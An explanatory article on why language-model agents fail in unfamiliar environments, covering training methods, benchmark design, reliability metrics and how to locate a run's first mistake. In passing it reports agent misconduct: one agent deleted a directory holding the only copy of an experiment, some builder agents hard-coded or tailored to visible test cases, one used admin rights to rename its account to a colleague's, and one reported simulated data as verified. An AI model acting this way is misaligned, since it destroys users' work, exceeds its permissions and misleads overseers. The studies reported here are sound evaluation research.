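# Why language-model agents fail in new environments and make errors, and what corrects them

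## How a language-model agent decides, and what counts as failure

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. It reads an observation, writes some reasoning, chooses an action, receives the result and repeats until the task is over or it reaches the step limit. In such a loop, the kind of model that answers a single question in a chat window can repair a software project, buy a product from a website or search for facts it does not hold in memory. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, with its own observations, permitted actions and rules. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and tracks the state of the task. A run is one complete attempt, from instruction to final step (many papers call it a trajectory or rollout).

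Language-model agents often succeed in the environments their developers tuned them for and fail in others, and one early error can spoil a long run. To explain such a failure, we need to know what information the agent had when it chose an action, and whether the fault lies in a single step or in the outcome of the whole run. A household chore can serve as an example.

### A run in a kitchen

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the loop in the form that later studies build on. They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to mix written reasoning with actions. One test environment was ALFWorld, a text-only simulated household. In one run, the instruction is to put a clean knife on a countertop. The first observation lists the contents of the kitchen, including six cabinets, three drawers, three countertops, a fridge and a sink, but does not indicate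 where a knife might be.

The model first plans to find a knife, clean it at the sink and put it on a countertop. It then lists the likely places and decides to check them in order. These sentences change nothing in the kitchen. ALFWorld replies "OK", and the sentences stay in the model's input, where later choices can draw on them. The model's first action in the kitchen is to go to cabinet 1, and it finds only a bowl there. It finds no knife in the other cabinets, in the drawers or on the first countertop, but there is one on the second countertop. The model notes that it must now take the knife, and takes it. It notes that the sink comes next, goes there and cleans the knife. Then it goes to countertop 1 and puts the knife down. The whole run takes sixteen actions.

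The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses. It assigns a probability to every possible next action, given the instruction and everything that has happened so far:

π(next action | instruction, history)

The history holds all earlier observations and actions. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, count the written reasoning as part of each action, whereas Yao and colleagues treated a thought as a separate action that does not change the environment. The difference matters little in practice. Either way, the agent's knowledge of this particular kitchen is in the history, while its general knowledge of kitchens is in the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Yao and colleagues always took the model's most probable output. Many other harnesses choose outputs at random according to their probabilities, so two runs of the same task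 can diverge at any step.

### Wrong steps and failed runs

Yao and colleagues also ran the model in the same kitchen with a prompt whose example runs contained actions but no reasoning. This time it found the knife sooner, in the second place it looked. It then carried the knife to countertop 1 and tried to clean it with the sink without having gone to the sink. ALFWorld returned "Nothing happens." The model went to another countertop, tried to pick up a second knife, and got the same response. After that it kept moving among the three countertops, repeating commands that had already failed. On 134 games that were not in the prompts, the model solved 71% with the best of six prompts that included reasoning and 45% with the best of six that did not.

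In that run a wrong step led to a failed task, but the two do not always go together. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs by recent models, among them versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, on software repair, terminal work and biological data analysis. They count a step as an error if it meets three conditions:

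- the agent commits to something, and does not merely look at the environment;
- the choice is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point, without hindsight;
- the step leads the task away from any path that could still solve it.

The third condition has to mean "away from a solution unless something later makes up for it", because Rahman and colleagues explicitly allow a later step to offset an error, and a literal reading would rule out recovery. The run's first mistake is the earliest step that meets all three conditions.

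Under this definition, careless behavior is not always an error. In the successful kitchen run, the agent walked past three closed cabinets and three closed drawers without opening any. That was a careless way to look for a knife, but it was not an error because every route to the goal stayed open. The first mistake in the unsuccessful run is harder to identify. One reader could place it at the cleaning command, and another at the move to countertop 1 just before it. Trained annotators have the same difficulty. Two of them reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 when identifying the first mistaken step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

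After a first mistake, the agents in this audit still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. Some runs also fail without any single decisive mistake. Research agents, which gather and combine sources to answer hard questions, also make errors in runs that succeed. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), annotators marked 6.3% of the segments in successful runs as errors, against 17.4% in failed ones. Errors are thus a good sign that a run may fail, but looking for them is a poor substitute for checking the result.

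*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for coding agents that work in a terminal. It calls a problematic step an error and the final outcome a failure. The paper records when the "decisive error" occurs, which is the step that an annotator, looking back over the whole run, judges to have determined the failure. This need not be the first error, so a figure for when runs go wrong depends on which step the annotators were looking for. Zhao and colleagues caution that "unrecoverable" means only that they saw no agent recover from a given point, and that a better agent might have.

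Whether a run counts as a success depends on what the environment's checker measures. WebShop, a simulated online shop, scores agents in two ways. The products that PaLM-540B with reasoning chose had 66.6% of the requested features on average, and they met every requirement in 40.0% of runs. A checker can also miss damage. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The benchmark scored the run as solved, although that directory held the only copy of a long experiment.

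### The test environments

Much of the experimental work on why agents fail uses a handful of small text environments, where researchers can run an agent thousands of times. Frameworks such as *AgentGym-RL* (2025) bundle several of these environments, which partly explains why the same ones appear in so many papers.

| Environment | Task | Actions and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Buy a product that fits a written request, from 1.18 million real items | Search and click; partial credit for a near match |
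| SearchQA | Answer a question with the help of a search engine | Search or answer; the answer is right or wrong |
| TextCraft | Make an item from the game Minecraft out of its ingredients | Get, craft or check the inventory; all or nothing |
| ALFWorld | Do a household chore | Go to, open, take, clean, heat and so on; "Nothing happens" after any invalid action |
| BabyAI | Follow an instruction such as "go to the yellow ball" in a grid world | Turn, move, pick up, open doors; the environment supplies the available actions |
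| SciWorld | Carry out an experiment in a simulated laboratory | Similar to ALFWorld, with specialised tools and a larger set of actions |
| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target | Moves on a grid; some pushes trap the box for good |
| FrozenLake | Cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole | Four directions; in the slippery version a move can go sideways |

The rules in such a table do not fully define an environment, since the same puzzle can be presented to the model in different forms. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave their agent the Sokoban board as a list of coordinates. When they presented it as a grid of symbols, training Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, brought no meaningful gains.

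### Three kinds of novelty

"It fails on new tasks" can describe quite different problems, depending on what is new.

The mildest case is a new task in a known environment. For example, an agent that has practised on knives now has to clean a lettuce. The commands and replies stay the same. Liu and colleagues call success on such a task in-domain generalisation, and define it by splitting each environment's tasks into non-overlapping training and evaluation sets.

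In the second case the task stays the same and the interface or the wording changes. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) rename the actions with either synonyms or meaningless symbols, and leave the tasks, the observations and the effects of each action unchanged. Every action keeps its written description, so an agent that works from the descriptions can still do the tasks, and a large fall in its score suggests that it was relying on the old names. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, distinguish changes in the user's query, the actions, the observations and the domain. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) sets a harder test by changing a condition of familiar terminal tasks, such as the version of an installed package, without notice. No description reveals the change, so the agent has to infer it from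 what its commands do.

Finally, the whole environment can be new, with different observations, actions and rules, as when an agent trained in the shop has to work in the laboratory. Environments used in training or tuning are called held-in, and those kept back for testing are called held-out. Training can improve performance much more in held-in environments than in held-out ones. When Xi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time, it gained between 15 and 65 points in that environment but an average of only 3.44 points in the others.

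A held-out environment can still be familiar to a model. For example, a model that has never trained in ALFWorld has still been trained on a great deal of text about kitchens. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses the term "unfamiliar environment" only for one whose rules the model's original training does not cover. In any other environment, an agent that improves with practice may only be recovering knowledge from that training.

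Papers also draw these boundaries in different places. Liu and colleagues count a move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain, although the pages and buttons differ. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, sorts methods by whether their tests involve unseen tasks, unseen tools or unseen environments. An unseen tool is harder for an agent to use than a familiar tool under another name. Checking what each experiment changed helps when comparing claims about generalisation.

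### Three ways to change an agent

The policy depends on the model's weights and on the text in its input. A remedy can work on either.

A learned prompt consists of instructions, notes or vectors (lists of numbers that take the place of words) that are derived from the agent's experience and added to the model's input. The model's weights don't change. The kitchen agent's weights were also fixed, and two example runs in its prompt, such as one of cleaning a lettuce, guided its behavior. But people wrote those examples by hand, so its prompt was not learned.

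Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model imitates example runs. Gu and colleagues describe the usual setup, in which a stronger model acts in the environment and developers collect its runs, often filtering them first. Training then makes each action in those runs more probable, given the history before it. Because training treats every example as good, the model also learns any pointless detours in the examples.

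Reinforcement learning changes the weights too, but it uses the agent's own runs and a reward for each, and it makes the actions from better-rewarded runs likelier. That requires a standard for "better". An older method, PPO, trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems and Xi and colleagues apply to agents, does without the second model. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method compares the runs with one another. Each run receives an advantage:

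advantage = (reward of the run − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If an agent attempts the knife task four times and succeeds once, its rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The successful run is 0.75 above the mean and each failed run is 0.25 below it. The squares of these distances, 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure, average 0.1875. The square root of that average is the standard deviation, about 0.433. Dividing each run's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives the successful run an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed run about −0.58. This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squares by the group size. Software that divides by one less than the group size would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5.

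The method makes a run's actions more probable when the advantage is positive and less probable when it is negative. It also has two terms that limit how far a single update can move the model and keep it close to a reference version of itself.

As a side effect of the division, a lone success counts for more than a success among several. If two of the four runs had succeeded, the advantages would have been only 1 and −1. Tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves therefore produce larger advantages, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's biases. If all four runs succeed or all four fail, no run differs from the mean, and the agent learns nothing from the group.

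In this basic form, every action in a run receives the same advantage, whether or not that action helped. If the sixteen-action kitchen run had been the only success in its group, walking past the closed drawers would have received 1.73, the same as cleaning the knife. In a failed run, picking up the right knife receives −0.58, as does the mistake that followed. Some of this should even out over many groups, since useful steps appear more often in successful runs. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards each reasoning step separately, but it needs a second model that can distinguish good steps from bad ones.

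## Measuring how an agent does in environments it has not met

Before looking for the cause of a failure, we need to know how often the agent fails and under what conditions. One run per task tells us little, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A sound test has five steps:

1. Choose the held-out environments before tuning starts, and hide them from whoever tunes the agent.
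2. Fix the harness, the step limit and the checker.
3. Run every task several times.
4. Repeat the test with reworded instructions and an altered interface.
5. Report each environment separately, and give the spread between runs as well as the average.

Skipping a step can change the result by tens of points.

### Keeping the test cases out of sight

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a developer's own test results can mislead. The developer is itself an agent, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness. It has to build a working agent that meets a written requirement, such as translating scientific PDFs. In ten of the tasks, it starts from an empty folder and can try its product on two example cases. Wang and colleagues then freeze the product and run it on six cases the developer has never seen.

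Five models attempted these ten tasks. Eleven of the 50 builds finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the visible examples, but those eleven averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of the eleven hard-coded the two visible examples.

Only part of this gap is overfitting. The unseen cases also cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out, so a builder could score badly by leaving work undone. Many of the delivered agents did not work at all. Of the runs on unseen cases that Wang and colleagues traced, 58.1% failed a basic validity check, usually because the program exited with an error.

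Five other tasks allow a cleaner comparison because their visible and unseen cases come from the same pool. In each, the builder improves an existing agent's score on a public benchmark. On average, the selected version gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Even a careful builder should see a smaller gain on unseen cases, because the procedure keeps the version with the highest visible score, and the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly luck. But some builders also tailored their agents to the visible cases. On PinchBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorted tasks by keyword and wrote a playbook for each visible category. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

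To measure performance in new environments, developers have to hold back whole environments, since tasks from the same environment share commands and rules. Once developers change the agent in response to the held-out results, those environments no longer count as held-out. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the way developers build the held-out set among the causes of unstable agent rankings, along with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulties, the runtime and the judge.

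### Fixing the harness, the limits and the checker

ShellBench is a benchmark of 100 everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill. The OpenClaw Foundation, which makes one of the harnesses in the comparison, developed it with several partners. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), the November announcement, covered 12 models and 53,100 runs. The December version of the paper, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), covers 19 models and 84,600 runs, in five harnesses and at three levels of model effort. A typical task combines a request of about 43 words with a workspace of about 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. The agent passes only if it meets every requirement for correctness and safety. ShellBench tests the mildest kind of novelty, because its tasks are new to the agents but use familiar things such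 as files, emails and terminals.

Most of the variation came from the model. Among the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the best and worst models in a harness differed by a median of 47.9 points, while a model's best and worst harnesses differed by a median of 8.3. Among the five strongest models, however, the harness mattered slightly more than the model (9.6 points against 7.9). GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of its runs in the Hermes harness and 53.2% in Claude Code. The effort setting can matter even more. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% at its lowest setting to 66.4% at its highest, whereas Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. A comparison of two agents should therefore use the same harness for both and include their effort settings.

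A step or time limit can also turn a success into a failure. An agent that would have finished at step 60 fails under a limit of 50 steps, so it helps to count runs that hit the limit separately. In the main AgentSWE experiment, only 15 of 270 unseen runs reached the limit of 600 seconds. Wang and colleagues then repeated the builds with a limit of 1,500 seconds. No run reached the new limit, yet a third still produced no valid result, so lack of time was not the main problem.

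The checker's rules can affect the pass rate more than any of the factors above. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to recommend a restaurant that suits a whole group and name the files that support its choice. Koc and colleagues report that agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, but only 220 runs passed. Another 518 failed solely because the answer did not name the supporting files. Counting those as passes would raise the pass rate from 26% to 87%. Either rule is defensible, but the tester has to choose one before seeing the results.

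A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades 90 of the 100 tasks. People who graded a sample of individual requirements without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with 186 of its 198 passes, but with only 64 of its 80 fails. A single requirement can decide a run's result, so one wrong verdict in either direction can change it. Koc and colleagues did not compare the model's grades for whole runs with human grades.

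### pass@k and pass^k

There are two common ways to summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run of a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.998, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. Which figure matters depends on how people use the agent. Pass@k is the relevant measure if the agent writes code and a reliable set of tests can pick out a working version. For an agent that issues refunds nobody checks, pass^k is closer to what the owner needs to know.

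The average success rate does not determine either figure. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. The average is still 80%, but pass^4 is (1 + 0.6⁴) ÷ 2 = 0.56. If it always solved 80% of the tasks and never solved the rest, pass^4 would be 0.80. So pass^k has to be calculated for each task and then averaged. Raising the overall average to the power k treats all tasks as equally hard and gives too low a figure.

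The usual estimate of pass^k for a single task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. For example, if four of five runs succeed, there are ten ways to pick three runs, and four of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 0.51, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

The ShellBench results for GPT-6 Astra, the model with the highest average, show that real tasks vary widely in difficulty. It passed 62.5% of single attempts. When it attempted each task three times under the same conditions, it passed every time on 48.8% of tasks, some of the time on 26.3%, and never on 24.9%. If every task were equally hard for it, it would have passed every time on about 24% of tasks and never on about 5%. Koc notes that some of the variation between attempts may come from the judge,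 which graded each run only once. The tasks with mixed results are a convenient place to start debugging, because developers can compare a successful run and a failed run of the same task step by step.

These measures are easy to misread. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 75% and 49% describe the same sets of three attempts, but Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, described them as an accuracy of 75% in one test that dropped to 49% when the test was repeated twice.

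### How many runs are enough

Small gains take a lot of runs to detect. Suppose an agent solves 37% of tasks in held-out environments and a remedy raises this to 40.4%. That gain of 3.4 points is about the size of the average gain that Xi and colleagues found in environments where their agent had not trained. The number of independent runs needed for each version of the agent is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

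p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size. With p₁ = 0.37 and p₂ = 0.404, the formula gives about 3,200 runs per version. Detecting a 10-point gain from the same base would take about 380 runs per version.

Repeated runs of one task violate this formula's assumption of independence, because an easy task is easy every time. On ShellBench, a single GPT-6 Astra result has a variance of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. A set of three attempts with mixed results has a sample variance of one third, and 26.3% of the sets were mixed, so the variance between runs of the same task is about 0.263 ÷ 3 = 0.088. The other 63% of the variance comes mainly from differences between tasks, and repeating the tasks does not reduce it. For an agent like this, running 100 tasks 32 times each (3,200 runs)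 would predict its success rate on new tasks only about as precisely as 160 independent runs.

After a few runs of each task, adding new tasks is more informative than repeating the old ones. Running both versions of the agent on the same tasks also helps, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. The same reasoning applies to environments. In a test with five held-out environments, one may account for the whole average gain, so the result for each should be reported separately.

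If the fix involves training or building something, that step needs repeating too. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol add the same feature to a tutoring agent three times under identical conditions. The resulting agents scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Anyone who built only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion, however many times they tested it.

### Rewording the task and altering the interface

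Repeated runs of an unchanged task show how much an agent's behavior varies, but not whether it depends on details that are bound to change, such as the wording of a request. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) tested both. It scored 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on twelve metrics in four groups.

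| Group | Metrics | How the study measures them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar use of resources | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept under tool faults, interface changes and rewording | Simulated faults, changed data formats, five paraphrases per task |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score, which combines the two | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
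| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation; severity of the violations | A language model reads the record of the run |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it solves than on those it fails. An agent that reports 70% every time and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

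The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 466 questions that require skills such as web browsing, coding and reading files, and the study used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service. The study used 26 of its 50 airline tasks and left out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Every model sometimes failed tasks it had solved in another run, even though the researchers turned off random sampling in every model where they could. Agents tended to choose similar types of actions from run to run, but in a different order. Rewording the instructions, with the typos and abbreviations of ordinary users, hurt some models much more than others. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on GAIA newer models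 were no better at identifying their wrong answers. The project's current website, Princeton University's *Key Findings*, reports the same pattern and recommends repeating such tests at regular intervals, in case an agent gets worse without anyone noticing.

Interface changes and tool faults did little harm to most models, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. The interface changes were mild, such as renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM, and left the actions and rules the same. The test software triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but the code printed in the paper then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so a fault would reach the agent in about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their changes cover only part of what agents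 meet in practice.

The robustness scores should also be reported with the underlying accuracy, because each score is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 60% to 45% scores 0.75, while one that solves 10% of tasks both before and after the change scores 1.

### Hidden rules, noise and change

A harder test changes the environment while the agent is working. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) does this with a grid game. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 block of squares around it. By default the map shows only two keys, so the agent has to find the third by trying tiles whose effects are not in the instructions. Some of what it sees is wrong, moves can fail, and hazards spread. Conditions shift every 25 steps,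 the game moves the agent elsewhere every 50, and after 100 steps the agent's actions can become less reliable or carry a larger penalty.

Five models played 50 random games at each of three sizes, with all of these difficulties switched on. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
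| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that larger grids are harder and that the ranking of the models is unstable. But with only fifty games, a win rate of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. GPT-5.2's fall from 48% to 26% is probably real, but most of the changes in ranking could be chance.

The record of the agents' actions is more informative. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early steps looking around than the other leading models did, and it needed fewer steps in the games it won. Qwen3, which ran without extended reasoning, used up most of its energy early by trying unknown tiles and won one game in 150.

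Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also switched on one difficulty at a time, with some odd results. GPT-5.2, for instance, won nearly every game when the game moved it every 10 steps. But each of these results comes from only five games, and an agent that wins half its games will win at least four out of five about 19% of the time. The main comparison has no undisturbed games, so the claim that agents do much worse in realistic conditions than in clean ones also depends on these small samples. Testing one difficulty at a time is still useful for diagnosis, provided that each condition gets a few hundred games.

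### Will better models close the gap?

The strongest current agents complete about six in ten of ShellBench's errands. Averaged over harnesses and effort settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%. At the highest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra led with 66.4%. Across all models, 11.2% of the runs that met every correctness requirement broke a safety requirement. Specialist work is harder. Stanford University's *Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1* has 70 tasks from scientists' own research, and the best agent on its first leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 30.0%. That leaderboard does not include the models that now lead ShellBench, so current agents may well do better.

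One could argue that unreliability is temporary, since scores keep rising. An agent that always succeeds is also consistent, so on a fixed set of tasks pass^k has to rise as the success rate approaches 100%. Raising the success rate on every task from 80% to 95% would lift pass^4 from 0.41 to 0.81. ShellBench offers some support for this view. Averaged over all models and harnesses, 62% of passing attempts came from sets in which all three attempts passed. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 78%.

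Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect, and that researchers build harder benchmarks as models improve. They add that, of two agents with the same accuracy, one may fail on a known set of tasks, which people can take over, while the other fails unpredictably. Their measurements partly support them, since two years of rising accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. But their measure of consistent outcomes deliberately removes the effect of accuracy, so it can stay flat while users see fewer failures. The data also cover only two benchmarks, each with one harness, and end before GPT-6 Astra.

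As scores rise, agents will probably become more dependable on the tasks that developers measure and work on. It is much less clear that they will become more dependable in environments nobody has tuned them for. AgentSWE's builders included two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the gap between visible and unseen cases was still wide. To settle the question, researchers would have to test successive generations of models on the same held-out environments and keep them out of training throughout, which none of these studies did.

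## Finding the step at which a run went wrong

A success rate measures how often an agent fails, but developers have to read individual runs to find out why. Reading from the beginning works better than starting with the failed test or wrong answer at the end, because the end seldom reveals the cause. In the audit by Rahman and colleagues, about 84% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that was correct in itself.

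### How to read a failed run

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) annotated 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. The procedure below combines their rules with those of Rahman and colleagues. Its last step comes from experiments that restart an agent partway through a run.

1. Find out what ended the run. If the harness or the model's provider stopped it, record that separately from the agent's mistakes.
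2. Read from the first step without looking ahead. Label each step correct or incorrect on the evidence the agent had at that point.
3. Mark the earliest incorrect step as the first mistake. If no step qualifies, record that there is none.
4. Sort the incorrect steps into root faults, which are fresh errors, and cascades, which follow from an earlier error. A step that would have made sense if the agent's mistaken belief had been true is usually a cascade.
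5. Look for anything in the agent's input that contradicted the mistaken belief. Note whether the agent acted on it, mentioned it or passed over it.
6. If possible, restart the agent several times from just before the suspected step, with the original action and with a corrected one.

Wang and colleagues describe a run that shows why the order matters. It took place in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company, and is not one of their 95 runs. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then clone the repository and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes,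 with the repository not cloned and the account still under the wrong name.

Everything that decided the outcome of this run happened in roughly the first 17 of its 98 agent actions. Someone who starts at the end sees an agent waiting for a reply that never came, and each turn of waiting looks reasonable. Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the decision to rename the account. Nothing in the task called for changing accounts, and the agent could have searched the staff directory. A strict reader might place the first mistake at the misdirected message instead, because the agent could still have written to the real Alex after renaming the account.

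The agent's waiting is a cascading error, since waiting would have been sensible if Alex had received the question. The misdirected message is harder to classify. If the new account name led the agent to confuse two people, the message followed from the renaming. If the agent would have written to the wrong person anyway, the run has two root faults, and correcting only one would not be enough to make it succeed. Restarting the agent with its original account name would help show which happened. The agent also received two observations that were evidence against its belief, and it acted on neither.

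### The most common errors are mostly consequences

For the TRAVERSE benchmark, Rahman and colleagues labelled 1,851 runs on terminal tasks, 565 on software repair and 102 on biological data analysis. Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed slightly better on whether a run contained a mistake (kappa 0.77) than on where it was. For the biology runs, the annotators' screen also showed the correct answer and suggestions from a language model, which makes it harder to judge a step only on what the agent knew.

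People decided which steps were wrong, but a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided what kind of error each one was. It sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into ten families. The five largest are:

| Family | Typical error | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | An invalid command, or a failed one repeated | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning | A strategy that cannot solve the task | 24.0% | 46% |
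| Reasoning | A false assumption about the code | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | Relying on a program that is not installed | 6.9% | 75% |
| Self-monitoring | Seeing trouble without changing course | 4.3% | 19% |

Most of the bad commands that produce error messages follow from an earlier error. Planning and reasoning errors account for 46% of first mistakes, and action errors for only 24%. Counting error messages would therefore overstate how much the agent needs to get better at writing commands.

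Action errors still account for more root faults than planning or reasoning errors do. Only 35% of them are root faults, but the family is so large that this comes to about 1,100, compared with about 770 for planning and 520 for reasoning. These counts are approximate, because a second model that sorted the same mistakes into root faults and cascades agreed with the first only moderately (kappa 0.64). Agreement on the 88 detailed categories within the families was only 0.30, so a broad diagnosis such as "planning error" is more trustworthy than a very specific one.

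After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs failed, and in 38.5% the agent never acknowledged in its written reasoning that anything had gone wrong. When agents did notice, an error message had usually alerted them. They caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven. A wrong step also makes the next one much more likely to be wrong, so errors late in a run more often result from earlier ones. Root faults make up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last.

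### Why software agents recover more often

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 72% of software runs but in 19% of terminal runs (which Rahman and colleagues call "computer use"). Software agents recovered more often even though their reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, whereas terminal agents usually noticed theirs.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. When an agent repairs a program, tests show whether each fix has worked, so the agent can reach a working solution without ever recognising its original mistake. Many terminal tasks have no such test, so the agent may know that something is wrong but be unable to tell whether its latest repair has worked.

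Their comparison of agents that noticed the mistake with agents that did not fits this account. Noticing made almost no difference within each domain. Among software agents, 76% recovered whether or not they noticed. Among terminal agents, 18% recovered if they noticed and 16% if they did not. Noticing appears harmful when the domains are pooled, because most of it happens in terminal tasks, where recovery is rare anyway.

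But Rahman and colleagues did not vary the feedback itself, and software and terminal tasks differ in other ways, including difficulty. A more direct experiment would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without access to the tests.

Acting on a warning may matter more than acknowledging it. Zhao and colleagues found visible error signals in 74% of successful terminal runs and 72% of failed ones. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed runs before recovery became impossible. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because recovery in failed runs became impossible a median of one step after the decisive error, which left little time for a response to count.

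### Evidence the agent already had

Mistakes tend to happen early in a run, well before they become visible. In the failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the median length was 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, the point of no recovery at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run.

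An error can stay hidden for many steps. In one of the terminal runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked, but the agent was still outside the repository. It wrote every page of the site in the wrong place and saw the first error message only at step 23, when it tried to save its work.

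Zhao and colleagues reviewed the whole run and placed the decisive error at step 2. That label is debatable if the agent is judged only on what it knew at the time, because a successful change of folder also prints nothing. Step 6 is more clearly a mistake. The agent tried to create a new branch, a separate line of work in the repository. That command normally prints a message naming the new branch, but again there was no output. This gave the agent a reason to check where it was, but it began building instead.

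Agents in failed runs often overlook evidence of their errors. Wang and colleagues report that in 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), no agent acted on the evidence. The agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one case, an agent responsible for checking results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Even when agents responded to trouble, they never fully removed the error, typically changing the next action but keeping the belief behind it.

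The sample contains only failed runs, so the 88% figure does not measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. Runs in which an agent used the evidence would often have succeeded and so been left out. The figures also depend on the judgment of a language model, Claude, which annotated all the runs, with a separate instance for each. Wang and colleagues have no measure of how well it agrees with people on whether evidence was present or used.

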